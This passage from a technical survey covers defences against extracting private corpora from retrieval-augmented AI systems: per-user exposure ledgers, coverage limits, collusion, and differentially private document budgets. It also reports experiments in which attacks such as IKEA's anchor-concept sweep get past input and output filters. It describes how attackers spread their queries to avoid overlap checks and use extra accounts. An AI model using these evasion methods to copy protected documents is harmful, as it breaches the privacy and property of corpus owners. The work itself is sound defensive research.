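Tracking what each user has accessed is harder when the documents change. Marks and colleagues assumed a database that never changes. *A comprehensive view on quantity based aggregation for cadastral databases* (Al Khalil, Gabillon and Capolsini, 2017) describes an auditor for the land register of French Polynesia, where people sell, merge and split parcels. The auditor keeps a user's access history when a parcel is sold, because erasing it might give blocked users information that the auditor had withheld. When parcels merge or split, it erases the history of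 those parcels. A RAG operator who cuts the documents into new chunks faces a similar choice. Starting an empty ledger would give every extractor a new allowance, so it seems safer to mark a new chunk as exposed if it contains any text from an exposed one.

### Overlap becomes a reassuring sign

Suppose a clinic's assistant has twelve chunks and retrieves three per question. Chunks 1 to 4 are about asthma. One user runs an anchor-concept sweep, and another, a patient, asks four questions about asthma.

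| Question | Sweep retrieves | Sweep's coverage | Patient retrieves | Patient's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 12 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 12 |
| Second | 4, 5, 6 | 6 of 12 | 1, 2, 4 | 4 of 12 |
| Third | 7, 8, 9 | 9 of 12 | 1, 3, 4 | 4 of 12 |
| Fourth | 10, 11, 12 | 12 of 12 | 2, 3, 4 | 4 of 12 |

Any two of the patient's questions retrieve two chunks in common, while no two of the sweep's queries retrieve the same chunk. An auditor applying the classical rule with a maximum overlap of one would refuse the patient's second question but let the sweep copy the entire corpus.

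The overlap rule fails because an extractor doesn't need to cancel out other values, as someone deducing a salary from totals does. The first answer already reveals content, and retrieving the same chunk again wastes part of a question. Overlap is still a sign of an attack only when someone keeps returning to one document, for instance to find out whether it is in the corpus.

Simple arithmetic links the two quantities. After t questions the system has filled kt places in retrieved sets, each with either a chunk that is new to the user or a repeat. The sweep gets twelve new chunks and no repeats, while the patient gets four new chunks and eight repeats. Wang and colleagues, who devised the anchor-concept sweep, score their attack by the share of places that hold a new chunk, which is 1 for the sweep and one third for the patient. Their program is designed to avoid overlap, and Qi and colleagues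 report that many other extraction methods also prioritize diverse queries.

The same relation holds for ordinary questions. Kim and colleagues drew random groups of fifty questions from five collections and compared each group's coverage with its average Jaccard overlap, which is the number of chunks two retrieved sets share divided by the number of distinct chunks in the two sets combined. Coverage fell as overlap rose in all five collections, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.98.

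An auditor should still measure the union of retrieved chunks directly, because an extractor can manipulate the overlap. If the sweep asks each of its four questions twice, half the retrieved chunks are repeats and its score drops from 1 to 0.5, close to an ordinary user's, but its coverage is still twelve of twelve. Extra queries cannot lower coverage, because a chunk never leaves the union. The reversal also matters for budgets that limit how often each document can be used. Zhang (2026) points out in *From One Query to Many* that queries spread over disjoint documents do not exhaust any budget that a later query needs.

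### What the ledger counts and what the reader learns

The operator can log exactly which chunks the system passed to the model. Only the later judgments are imprecise, because they depend on what the text means: how much of a chunk the answer disclosed, whether another chunk contains the same information, and what a reader can infer from several answers together.

The ledger can overcount the amount disclosed. Suppose every chunk in the clinic's corpus has ten sentences, and the patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with asthma. The assistant retrieves chunks 1, 2 and 3 and replies with one sentence from chunk 2. The ledger now lists three chunks, or thirty sentences, although the patient received one.

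Marks and colleagues accepted the same kind of error, counting a query that returned only a name from the phone book as much as one that returned the full entry. There is good reason to do this in RAG too, because repeats aren't counted. The patient can ask a follow-up question and get more of chunk 2 without adding to the total, so the first retrieval has to count for everything the user could later draw from the chunk.

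Duplicated content causes the opposite error, an undercount. If chunk 12 paraphrases chunk 3 and the sweep stops after three questions, the ledger lists nine of the twelve chunks (75%), but the extractor has the content of ten (83%). The ledger can therefore overcount or undercount the knowledge extracted. It still gives an upper limit for verbatim text, because the model cannot copy a private passage it never received unless the passage was in its training data.

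An operator could correct for duplicates by grouping chunks with similar embeddings and counting the whole group as retrieved when any chunk in it is. With chunks 3 and 12 in one group, there are eleven groups, and the sweep has covered nine of them, or 82%. But the operator has to decide how similar two chunks must be. "Install hotfix 12" and "Install hotfix 13" have almost the same embedding but contain different instructions. A loose criterion would merge them, and might count a whole topic against a customer after one question, while a strict one would miss many paraphrases. Because semantic overlap is an estimate, it seems sensible to base a hard limit on exact overlap, which is recorded, and to use semantic overlap to choose which accounts a person should review.

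Inference is harder to correct for. Marks and colleagues describe an attack on their phone book that reveals protected information: who works in room 307 of building 1. The user asks for everyone in building 1 and gets Brown, Jones, Stevenson, Helmick and Sheets. Queries about rooms 305 and 455 return Stevenson, Brown and Sheets. By elimination, Jones and Helmick are in room 307, although no query mentioned that room.

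Their remedy depends on each entry having a key, here the name. The auditor counts every query that returns the name of someone who might be in the protected room. They proved that this protects the set completely against queries, though not against outside knowledge. A paragraph of prose has no such key. One chunk may say that two doctors at the clinic prescribe a certain drug, and another that one of them has retired. A reader can combine the two to infer a fact stated outright in a third chunk that was never retrieved. The auditor's ledger has no entry for that third chunk, and the auditor could find the connection only by reasoning about the content of the whole corpus.

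### A limit that the operator has to choose

According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), the main purpose of a statistical database is to reveal information about the population as a whole. Disclosing individual values is not part of that purpose, so an auditor can forbid it entirely and the database remains useful. A RAG answer, however, is supposed to disclose what particular documents contain. Wang, Agrawal and El Abbadi made a similar point about online shops, which hold individual product records instead of aggregates. They argued that restricting queries or distorting results would violate the open nature of such a site, and chose to detect suspicious visits instead.

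An auditor of sum queries can calculate whether the answers so far determine somebody's salary. No comparable calculation shows that disclosing 30% of a corpus is safe and disclosing 31% is not. The operator has to set the limit as a matter of policy, weighing the value of the documents against the needs of users. Al Khalil and colleagues faced this problem under French law. The commission that oversees access to administrative documents allows occasional requests for extracts from the land register, but "occasional" has no clear definition. Officials in French Polynesia had to interpret the term before anyone could write a program to enforce it.

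A single percentage also treats all chunks as equally valuable. With a limit of four chunks, a user of the clinic's assistant can still take everything on asthma, which may be the only part a competitor wants. Al Khalil and colleagues addressed this with local limits. Each parcel forms a zone with its neighbours, and no user may learn the owners of every parcel in the largest zones. They rejected fixed administrative districts because someone could target an area that straddles a boundary and stay within the limit on both sides.

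A RAG operator could define zones in the same way, by grouping each chunk with those nearest to it by embedding. But a limit on each zone would stop the asthma patient, who has good reason to read all four chunks. Local limits make sense where ordinary users need only a few items from each area, as in a land register, but not where users tend to study one subject thoroughly.

Where no sharp line separates legitimate use from extraction, the auditor does not have to refuse queries outright. *Using Delay to Defend Against Database Extraction* (Jayapandian, Noble and colleagues, 2004) proposes making users wait. Under the paper's assumptions, queries that return a significant portion of the database take orders of magnitude longer than legitimate ones. A RAG service could slow an account down as the share of the corpus it has retrieved rises, so an honest user who reaches the threshold would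 wait longer but still get an answer.

### Whether a RAG auditor can be simulatable

A ledger is not simulatable by default, because users cannot predict its refusals from past queries and answers. Zhang notes that the number of times a document has been charged depends on the private corpus through retrieval and so must stay internal.

Suppose the clinic sets a limit of nine chunks and the sweep has reached it. The auditor then refuses every question that would retrieve an unseen chunk and answers the rest, so the extractor can infer from each refusal that the question matched a chunk it has not seen. In a law firm's corpus, a refused question about a particular takeover might suggest that the firm has a file on it.

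This leak is weaker than the one in classical auditing, where a refusal could disclose an exact value. The system always retrieves the three nearest chunks, so the unseen one may have little to do with the question. A choice between answering and refusing also conveys at most one bit of information, but one bit can reveal whether a file exists, which may be what somebody wants to know.

How much a refusal reveals depends on whether the protected grouping is public. Al Khalil and colleagues enforce two rules on the land register. The first stops users from learning all the owners in an area, and a refusal gives away little because the map is public. The second stops users from finding all the parcels of one owner. If Bob has identified several of Alice's parcels and the auditor then refuses his query about another, he can conclude that Alice owns that one too. Al Khalil and colleagues ruled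 out false answers because people have to be able to trust an official register. They block the neighbouring parcels as well, so a refusal no longer points to a single parcel. A RAG corpus is closer to the second case, because users do not know which documents lie near a question.

An auditor can avoid the leak by assuming that a new question would retrieve k new chunks, whatever it would actually retrieve. If the retrieved sets are hidden, the auditor has to assume the same about past questions, because as far as the user can tell, each of them might have retrieved k new chunks. The limit then becomes a quota on questions. With nine chunks allowed and three retrieved per question, every user of the clinic's assistant gets three questions, not counting exact repeats. The auditor refuses the patient's fourth question even though it would retrieve nothing new.

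Showing users the identifiers of all the chunks behind each answer removes much of this drawback. The user and the auditor then both know how many chunks past answers have covered, and the auditor refuses only if that number plus three would exceed nine. The auditor answers the patient, who has covered four chunks, because 4 + 3 = 7. It refuses the sweep's fourth question because the first three already covered nine chunks. The user can predict both decisions. However, an account near the limit is refused even harmless repeat questions. Showing sources also conflicts with differential privacy. Zhang shows that displaying an identifiable raw document breaks the guarantee, because the document could appear only if it was in the corpus.

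A third design ignores retrieval and looks only at the embeddings of the questions, refusing users whose questions are too widely spread. Anyone with the same embedding model can reproduce its decisions, so refusals reveal nothing about the documents. But this auditor has no information about which chunks are retrieved. "Why do I wheeze at night?" and "Can I keep a cat?" are far apart in wording, yet they may retrieve the same asthma chunks. In a large collection of support tickets, two nearly identical questions may retrieve different ones. An extractor can also calculate the score in advance and stay below the threshold. Users of a classical simulatable auditor can plan ahead too, but that auditor still guarantees that compromise, as it defines it, won't occur, and a score based on embeddings offers no such guarantee.

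Instead of refusing queries once a user's allowance runs out, a system could give partial answers. Marks and colleagues considered this but left open which entries to deliver and whether to say that some are missing. In RAG, the system could restrict the search to chunks it has already retrieved for that account. The patient could go on asking about asthma, and the extractor would get nothing from unseen chunks because the search would exclude them, although the moment of the switch would still reveal a little about past retrieval. However, the assistant may report no information on a drug interaction that an unseen chunk describes. A clinic would at least have to tell users that their answers may be incomplete.

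### One ledger for each user or one for everybody

The classical defence against collusion treats all users as one. In RAG, this would mean keeping a pooled ledger that counts a chunk as exposed once anyone has retrieved it. Suppose three patients of the clinic each have a different illness, and each illness takes up four chunks. With a pooled limit of nine chunks, the first two patients use up eight. The third patient's first question would retrieve three more, bringing the total to eleven. The auditor therefore refuses it, even though nobody has seen more than a third of the corpus.

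Real pooled ledgers may fill more slowly than this example suggests. Kim and colleagues ran 9,813 questions on a collection of 5,722 financial chunks, retrieving three chunks per question, and reached only 38% of the collection. On a clinical collection of 2,160 chunks, 1,709 questions reached 25%, even though a language model had written them to target chunks that earlier questions had missed. Retrieval kept returning the same popular chunks. Both figures are still far above the limit an operator might choose for a single account, such as 10%, and a busy service could receive that many questions in a week. If the pooled limit were high enough to keep the service running, a single extractor could take most of the chunks it allows.

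Separate ledgers avoid this but still allow collusion, since two accounts can each take half the corpus. Al Khalil and colleagues calculate the individual limits needed to prevent it. To keep x users from assembling all n items in a zone, the system can give each user at most ⌈n/x⌉ − 1 items, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the twelve chunks are one zone, protection against two colluders allows each user five chunks, which is enough for the asthma patient. With three colluders, the limit is three chunks, so the patient's second question fails. With four, the limit is two, and the assistant cannot answer even one question that uses three chunks.

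These limits assume that any user might be colluding with others, which the team considers too strong an assumption in practice. Their milder version applies the strict limit only after a user has looked up many parcels in several neighbouring zones. A RAG operator could similarly start with generous individual limits and tighten them for accounts whose coverage of the corpus rises unusually fast. The operator could also pool accounts that share a company or payment card, since those users can easily share answers.

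How well a per-user limit works depends on how hard it is to open another account. The land registry did not want strong authentication because it might discourage users, and it considered IP addresses sufficient. Al Khalil and colleagues therefore describe their protection against collusion as a deterrent to casual attackers, not serious ones. The same would apply to a public chatbot that anyone can use with a new email address. Per-user limits would work better for a paid service with verified business customers.

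### The researcher who reads everything

Suppose a trainee nurse at the clinic, preparing for an exam, asks the same four questions used in the sweep. The two users will do different things with the answers, but their log entries and ledgers are identical. Any rule that uses only the questions and the retrieved sets must therefore treat both users alike, whatever threshold the operator picks.

Detection therefore relies on the assumption that such people are rare. Wang, Agrawal and El Abbadi assumed that ordinary visitors have a specific task in mind and stay in one part of a catalogue. Their system's score depended on where the retrieved products lay in the catalogue as well as how many there were, so a concentrated visit and a scattered one could get different scores even with the same coverage. The system also checked whether the queries shared terms, as when someone planning a trip keeps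 entering "Chicago" and the same dates.

The test used 98,564 real visits to an online hosiery shop and 1,000 simulated attacks. The coverage monitor alone caught every attack and wrongly flagged between 0.05% and 0.24% of the real visits. These results are encouraging but come from an easy setting. The reconstructed catalogue had only 387 products, a search could return ten of them, and an attack typically took 78 to 158 searches. The simulated attackers paused between searches as people do, but did not pretend to have narrow interests. The real visits had no reliable labels. Two contained thousands of queries and covered nearly every product category. The researchers considered these obvious harvesting, although the log did not identify who made them.

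Classical auditing does not face this difficulty, because no user is entitled to an individual's salary and the auditor can ignore motives. A coverage limit can avoid it in the same way if the operator treats the limit as a condition of access. The nurse and the extractor then both reach the limit, but the nurse can explain why she needs more, and the operator can raise her limit without having accused her of anything.

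Honest users would also reach a permanent limit after enough years. Al Khalil and colleagues suggest regularly deleting a few of the oldest entries from each user's history, but this also helps a patient extractor. If a limit of 10% of the corpus reset fully every month, one account would need at least ten months to copy everything. The value of such a slow copy depends on how quickly the documents change. Jayapandian and colleagues show that, under reasonable assumptions about the rate of change, delays can ensure that an extractor never has a complete and current version. This would help protect documents that change often, such as a vendor's support tickets, but not a fixed text such as a novel.

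## Budgets that limit how often each document can be used

An extractor with enough accounts can get around a limit on each user's coverage. Another approach limits what all the answers together can reveal about any one document, regardless of who asks. It relies on differential privacy, the definition that grew out of Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attacks. In this research, a document is whatever the system stores and retrieves as one unit, which corresponds to a chunk.

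### What differential privacy guarantees

Take two corpora, D and D′, that are identical except that one has an extra document. A system M whose outputs are partly random is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection. δ is a small extra allowance, such as 1 in 10,000, which some systems set to zero. Suppose a clinic's assistant would mention a certain rare drug 1% of the time if one patient's record were missing. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding the record can multiply this by at most e^ε, or about 2.7, raising it to 2.7%. Someone who sees the drug mentioned therefore learns little about whether the record exists. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the drug could appear every time.

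Further processing of a private output causes no additional privacy loss, as long as it doesn't go back to the documents. This property is called post-processing. Privacy losses from separate outputs based on the same documents add up, which is called composition. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) explains that composition holds even if each query depends on earlier answers, or if the queries come from many analysts who coordinate only loosely.

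If a system gives 100 answers at ε = 10 each, the basic bound on the total ε is 100 × 10 = 1,000. The factor e^1000 has 435 digits, so this bound guarantees practically nothing. Zhang calculates that when each answer has an ε between 5 and 10, even the best of the more refined composition theorems lowers the total by less than 0.001.

### Letting documents vote on each word

*Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to generate a single private answer. The system retrieves up to 50 documents and gives each one to a separate copy of the language model. Each copy proposes the next word, and the system then picks a word partly at random, strongly favouring those that many copies proposed.

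In a later variant, a word with v votes gets the weight e^(εv/2). If ε = 1 for this choice, and 38 copies vote for "novel" and 12 for "book", then "novel" is e¹³, or about 440,000, times as likely to be chosen as "book". Adding or removing one document changes at most one vote, which changes a word's weight by a factor of only about 1.65.

The budget runs out quickly if every word draws on it. When asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, an early version of the method stopped after "The Great Gatsby is a". The improved version first runs a noisy check of whether the copies agree with the word the model would have written without documents. If they do, it uses that word and saves the budget for words that need the corpus. With this change, the private system mostly outperformed the same model without documents once ε reached 10 per answer.

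Voting works poorly for facts that few documents contain. If only one of the 50 documents names the right hotfix, the other 49 outvote it. Koga and colleagues left out questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents because they expected private methods to fail on them.

### How MURAG charges documents

A privacy filter tracks accumulated privacy loss and stops further use of the data before the loss exceeds a budget. The filter that Rogers and colleagues introduced halts the whole computation. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, gave each record its own filter, so the system drops only records that have used up their budgets. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, applied this idea to RAG in an algorithm called MURAG.

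The operator chooses a cost per question, ε_q, and the maximum number of times, M, that a document can pay it. Every document starts with a budget of Mε_q. For each question, MURAG then takes these steps:

1. It excludes every document with less than ε_q left.
2. Among the rest, it keeps those whose relevance score is above a fixed threshold.
3. It passes the k highest-scoring of these to the voting method, which writes the answer.
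4. It deducts ε_q from every document that passed the threshold, even those outside the top k.

The table tracks three invented documents with M = 2 and ε_q = 5. A real system would need dozens of matching documents per question for the voting to work.

| | Release note | Engineer's memo | Old ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After question 1, which matches the note and the memo | 5 | 5 | 10 |
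| After question 2, which matches the note and the ticket | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| After question 3, which matches the note and the memo | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The release note is retired after the second question, so only the memo contributes to the third answer. No document's total privacy loss can exceed 10, so the whole stream of answers has ε = Mε_q = 10, regardless of how many questions are asked or how many accounts ask them.

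This bound requires the fixed threshold. If MURAG took the 50 highest-scoring documents in the corpus, any document might push another out of the top 50, so each question would have to use some of every document's budget. With a fixed threshold, whether a document passes depends only on its own score, so a document below the threshold has no effect on the answer and uses none of its budget.

An exposure ledger that refuses questions can reveal that an unseen chunk exists. In MURAG, answers may get worse when a document retires, but the bound of Mε_q already covers anything a user could learn about that document from the change.

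### Choosing the threshold for each question

A fixed threshold wastes budget because scores vary between questions. A threshold low enough to find 50 documents for a difficult question might let through 300 for an easy one. All 300 would lose some of their budget, although the model would use only 50 of them.

Wu and colleagues' second algorithm, MURAG-ADA, sets a separate threshold for each question. It divides the scores into narrow bands and works down from the highest, counting the documents in each band and adding random noise to each count. It stops when the noisy total reaches k, and the threshold is the bottom of the last band counted. Each document belongs to one band and can affect only that band's count, so documents in bands that the algorithm never reaches use none of their budget.

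In the experiments, computing the threshold used 1.0 of each question's budget, so an ε_q of 10 leaves 9 for the answer. At that setting, the noise usually shifted the threshold by no more than 0.2, which is small given that most scores lay between 70 and 100.

### Results on hundreds of questions

Wu and colleagues used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and Trivia Questions, two standard collections of unrelated questions. They also used 400 questions, in 100 groups, from MQuAKE, a collection of linked questions. The corpus for all three was about 20 million Wikipedia documents. A fourth test used 100 patients' questions, with ChatDoctor, a collection of about 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors, as the corpus. The main experiments set M = 1.

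The table gives the share of retrieved documents that really were among the 50 most relevant.

| Question set | MURAG | MURAG-ADA | Exact threshold, without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 78.8% | 92.6% | 99.4% |
| Trivia Questions | 72.2% | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| MQuAKE | 17.6% | 40.7% | 43.5% |

Even an exact threshold reached only 43.5% on the linked questions. Most of this shortfall must come from retired documents, because the same threshold was nearly perfect on unrelated questions.

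With a total ε of 10, both algorithms gave more accurate answers than the models without documents in most cases. MURAG did better on unrelated questions, where the private threshold didn't help enough to justify the privacy budget it used, and MURAG-ADA did better on MQuAKE. A baseline that counted the privacy loss of each answer separately needed a total ε above 1,000 for comparable accuracy. Another baseline reduced the privacy loss by searching a random sample of the corpus, but it did worse than using no documents, since a 10% sample leaves only about five of 50 relevant documents.

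The models were small by current standards (1.3 to 7 billion parameters), and noise may affect larger ones less. Tang and Wang (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a different private method and found that a model with 32 billion parameters almost matched ordinary RAG at ε = 3 per answer. But these questions were about Wikipedia, which is in most models' training data. A private corpus would be a harder test because a model couldn't rely on its training data for the answers.

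Wu and colleagues also tested an attack that uses 30 questions to find out whether a particular conversation is in the ChatDoctor corpus. Its AUC was about 0.6 against ordinary RAG and about 0.5, no better than guessing, against both private algorithms. This is encouraging, but the formal guarantee is much weaker. Zhang, who co-wrote the MURAG paper, calculates that ε = 10 permits an AUC of up to 0.99995. The low score therefore applies only to one attack on one corpus, and a better attack might do much better. The test also measured whether an attacker could detect one document, not whether they could copy the corpus.

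Zhang found no justification based on real deployments for the common choice of ε = 10. The value seems to be common because it is where these methods become useful.

### When popular documents run out

With M = 1, a document can contribute to only one answer. After one customer asks about replication, the documents that passed the threshold are unavailable to everyone else. If another customer asks the same question, the answer has to come from less relevant documents or the model's own knowledge.

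Zhang uses a simple model to show how quickly documents become unavailable. If each question independently has a probability p of charging a document, the chance that the document is still available for question t is (1 − p)^(t−1) when M = 1. A document that matches 1% of questions has a half-life of about 70 questions, and one that matches 25% has a half-life of less than three.

The budgets also limit the service as a whole. If each of N documents can be charged at most M times and every question charges k documents, the budgets run out after MN/k questions. For a corpus the size of ChatDoctor, with M = 1 and k = 50, that is 200,000 / 50 = 4,000 questions, and popular documents would become unavailable long before then.

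Raising M keeps documents available for longer but also raises the bound on total privacy loss. With M = 5 and ε_q = 10, the total bound is 50. Keeping the total at 10 would leave only 2 for each answer, well below the level at which Koga and colleagues' method usually became useful. Refilling the budgets also raises the bound. If the operator refilled a budget of 10 every month, the bound after twelve allowances would be 120.

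Another remedy, which Wu and colleagues suggest, is to save private answers and use them as documents for later questions. Reusing them adds no privacy loss, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. This would work well for a support desk that receives the same question every day, but a saved answer cannot supply details it left out.

The effect of retirement therefore depends on how much the questions overlap. In the two sets of unrelated questions, most documents were relevant to only one or two questions. Patients at one clinic, or customers of one vendor, are likely to need the same documents far more often. An average score can also hide a decline in answer quality, because it combines answers given before and after the best documents retired. Zhang recommends plotting answer quality against position in the stream, which requires nothing extra.

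### Paying per answer or once in advance

MURAG is one of three approaches that Zhang compares. The bounds below assume 100 answers.

| Approach | Budget | Bound for all answers | What happens as questions continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers | 10 per answer | 1,000 | The guarantee weakens |
| MURAG | 10 per document, M = 1 | 10 | Documents retire |
| Synthetic corpus | 10, spent once | 10 | Nothing changes |

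Per-answer methods suit a service that expects few questions. Besides Koga and colleagues' voting, they include Tang and Wang's method, which answers the question separately from each of 80 documents and counts the words in the answers. If the most common words appear clearly more often than the rest, the system gives them to the model, which uses them to write the final answer. At about ε = 2 and above, this can improve on a model without documents, but the gains are modest. With one model, a score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 21.67 to 22.55 at ε = 2 and to 25.18 at ε = 8.

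Using a synthetic corpus keeps the total privacy loss from growing with each query. Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, group similar documents using noisy keyword counts, then have a language model write a new text for each group. The model chooses each word by combining predictions based on many documents, with a cap on the influence of any one. The service then searches only the synthetic texts, so the post-processing property of differential privacy lets it answer any number of questions without further privacy loss.

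The team tested this on medical records about 100 invented diseases, which no model could have learned about in training. With ε = 10, the system identified the correct disease in 61% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 85% to 87% for ordinary RAG and 0% without documents. In 100 attempts to extract a patient's name, ordinary RAG revealed between 81 and 90, while the synthetic corpus revealed about one on average.

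However, if the synthetic texts omit something, the system can't use it to answer any later question. The operator also has to regenerate the affected parts whenever documents change, which could be expensive for a vendor whose support tickets change every day.

### Does a document budget stop corpus extraction?

A document budget removes the problem of collusion because it limits how often each document can be used, regardless of which account sends the query. The operator also does not have to guess who is an extractor, so the trainee nurse who reads widely needs no special treatment.

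But the guarantee covers one document at a time, while an extractor usually wants the knowledge in the whole collection. For a group of m documents, the bound is m times as large. If 60 tickets describe the same repair, a total of 10 for each ticket becomes 600 for the repair, which gives no real protection. The voting method is designed to pass on facts that many documents share.

Mori and colleagues found that the outcome depends strongly on repetition. With one model, the synthetic corpus yielded correct answers to fewer than 1% of questions about diseases that appeared in 30 or fewer records, and to 79% of questions about diseases that appeared in more than 150. *RAG with Differential Privacy* (Grislain, 2024) likewise reports that a per-answer method works best when enough documents contain elements of the answer. An extractor would therefore get much of the common knowledge, while honest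 customers would lose access to a solution recorded in a single memo.

The best defence of the method is that it protects the most private information, such as names, unusual cases and exact wording, which tends to appear in only a few documents. Mori and colleagues argue that a system which reliably answered questions about a rare disease would also reveal that someone in the records had it. This argument makes sense for a hospital, but a software vendor's customers may pay mainly for solutions that appear in only a few documents.

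Retirement does little to slow an anchor-concept sweep. In the invented twelve-chunk clinic, the sweep retrieved each chunk once, so with M = 1 it would finish without needing a retired chunk. The asthma patient's first question would retire chunks 1, 2 and 3, and the second, which needs three chunks, would find only chunk 4. The budget therefore restricts the patient more than the extractor. The noise still limits what the extractor learns about any single chunk, but not how many topics the sweep covers.

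An operator could add a coverage limit, but the document budgets do not cover the information revealed by that limit's refusals. A quota on the number of questions would avoid this leak, but if the quota is set per account, an attacker could again get around it by using several accounts.

A hostile user can also retire documents on purpose. With M = 1, a competitor might need only one well-chosen question per product to make the best documents unavailable to real customers. Saved answers would reduce the damage, a higher M would slow the attack, and MURAG-ADA would limit each question to roughly k documents. None of these measures fully prevents the attack, because hostile and honest questions count equally against the budget.

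The guarantee can also be weaker than it looks for people with several records. A patient with 20 documents, each protected at ε = 10, has a combined bound of ε = 200. The bound multiplies in the same way when an operator cuts one long document into 20 chunks. Grislain suggests merging all of a person's records into a single document. This restores the guarantee if the operator knows whose records they are, but the merged document may be long and cover many subjects, which changes how the search ranks it and what text the model receives.

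### Why the sources must stay hidden

Many RAG services show the passages behind an answer so that users can check it. Showing them breaks the differential privacy guarantee for the original documents. If a document is not in the corpus, the probability of showing it is 0, so when it is in the corpus, differential privacy allows the system to show it with probability at most e^ε × 0 + δ = δ. With δ = 1 in 10,000, the system could show the document at most once in 10,000 times, and with MURAG, which has δ = 0, never. Increasing ε or picking the displayed sources at random does not change this limit.

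A synthetic corpus partly avoids this problem. The service can show synthetic passages freely because they are already private, but a passage that no doctor or engineer wrote is weak evidence that an answer is correct. An operator could also remove identifying details from citations, although this would need its own privacy analysis. An ordinary access agreement may suit users who must check the original text, such as lawyers, better than differential privacy.

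An attacker can also use the similarity scores that some services return with each result to work out whether a particular record is in the collection. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) protects the scores by adding noise and then moving any value outside the valid range of −1 to 1 back into it. Its guarantee covers one release, so a service that returned scores with every answer would also have to count each release against a budget.

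## Experiments on extraction and on defences that judge one query at a time

Coverage limits and document budgets hinder honest users, so an operator has reason to adopt them only if filters that judge one query at a time fail. In published experiments, such filters stop almost every query that tells the system to copy its documents, but have little effect on natural questions. It is harder to establish how much of a corpus an attacker can extract with natural questions, partly because the usual measure does not account for the size of the corpus.

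### Natural questions against the usual filters

Wang and colleagues tested their anchor-concept sweep, the Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack (IKEA), on RAG systems that combined one of two language models (LLaMA-3.1-8B or the much larger DeepSeek-v3) with one of two embedding models (MPNet or BGE). The attacker had an ordinary account and knew only the general topic of the corpus. For each run, GPT-4o wrote 256 questions. The three main datasets contained 112,000 exchanges between patients and doctors, 26,000 entries about Harry Potter and 1,270 about Pokémon.

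The team compared IKEA with two earlier attacks, RAG-Thief and DGEA (Dynamic Greedy Embedding Attack), which both instruct the model to reproduce the retrieved text. As Qi and colleagues describe them, RAG-Thief alternates between targeting new subjects and targeting text that probably comes just before or after what it has already copied, while DGEA targets parts of the embedding space far from everything copied so far, with queries that are not natural language.

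Each attack ran without filters, then against the three input filters together (the intent classifier, the keyword list and the restrictive instruction), and then against the output filter (the overlap check). The table gives the extraction efficiency, roughly the share of places in the retrieved sets that held a new chunk, for LLaMA with MPNet.

| Filters | Attack | Medical | Harry Potter | Pokémon |
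|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | RAG-Thief | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| None | DGEA | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| None | IKEA | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Input | RAG-Thief | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input | DGEA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input | IKEA | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Output | RAG-Thief | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Output | DGEA | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Output | IKEA | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The input filters stopped both earlier attacks completely and made little difference to IKEA. The output filter almost stopped DGEA but only partly stopped RAG-Thief. On the medical data, RAG-Thief scored higher with the output filter than without it, so the scores probably vary by several hundredths from run to run. That variation is much too small to explain the gap between 0 and 0.88.

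IKEA's result also held in other set-ups. Across all four combinations of language model and embedding model, its efficiency under the input filters ranged from 0.87 to 0.91 on the medical data, 0.61 to 0.69 on Harry Potter, and 0.40 to 0.56 on Pokémon. When the attacker had to infer the topic from the system's answers, the scores dropped by at most 0.05. Using a model with only 7 billion parameters to write the questions lowered the efficiency from 0.88 to 0.84. The attack therefore doesn't need a strong model, and newer models may not improve it much.

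An attacker can extract part of a corpus without planning the sequence of questions. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues had a language model simply generate questions about the topic. This reached an efficiency of 0.45 on the medical data, 0.37 on Harry Potter and 0.29 on Pokémon. In shorter medical runs of 128 questions, questions built from a shuffled list of anchor concepts scored 0.73, and the full attack, which adapts to the replies, scored 0.92. Starting with a varied list therefore accounted for more than half of the full attack's improvement over the baseline.

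IKEA recovers little of the original wording. Under the input filters, the ROUGE-L overlap between an answer and the closest retrieved chunk averaged 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for DGEA with no filter.

Some of the answers might also have come from the language model's training data instead of the corpus. To check, the team asked the model the same medical questions with and without retrieval. The answers' average semantic similarity to the documents was 0.71 with retrieval and 0.58 without it, so the corpus contributed to the similarity, but much of it comes from the shared subject. The attack also worked on BBC news articles published after LLaMA's training data ended, with an efficiency of 0.59.

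### Why high efficiency can mean low coverage

Wang and colleagues define extraction efficiency as

efficiency = different chunks retrieved by answered questions / (questions × chunks per question).

This formula does not include the size of the corpus. At four chunks per question, 256 questions retrieve 1,024 chunks, counting repeats, so an efficiency of 0.61 means about 625 different chunks. The table converts the results without filters into coverage and adds two datasets from the same experiments, one of legal contracts and one of general passages.

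| Corpus | Entries | Efficiency | Different chunks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 1,270 | 0.61 | 625 | 49% |
| Legal contracts | 14,000 | 0.58 | 594 | 4.2% |
| Harry Potter | 26,000 | 0.67 | 686 | 2.6% |
| Medical | 112,000 | 0.87 | 891 | 0.8% |
| General passages | 5,330,000 | 0.65 | 666 | 0.01% |

The medical attack was the most efficient of the five but reached less than 1% of its corpus. Efficiency tends to be higher in a large corpus because an attacker who has seen little of it rarely retrieves the same chunk twice.

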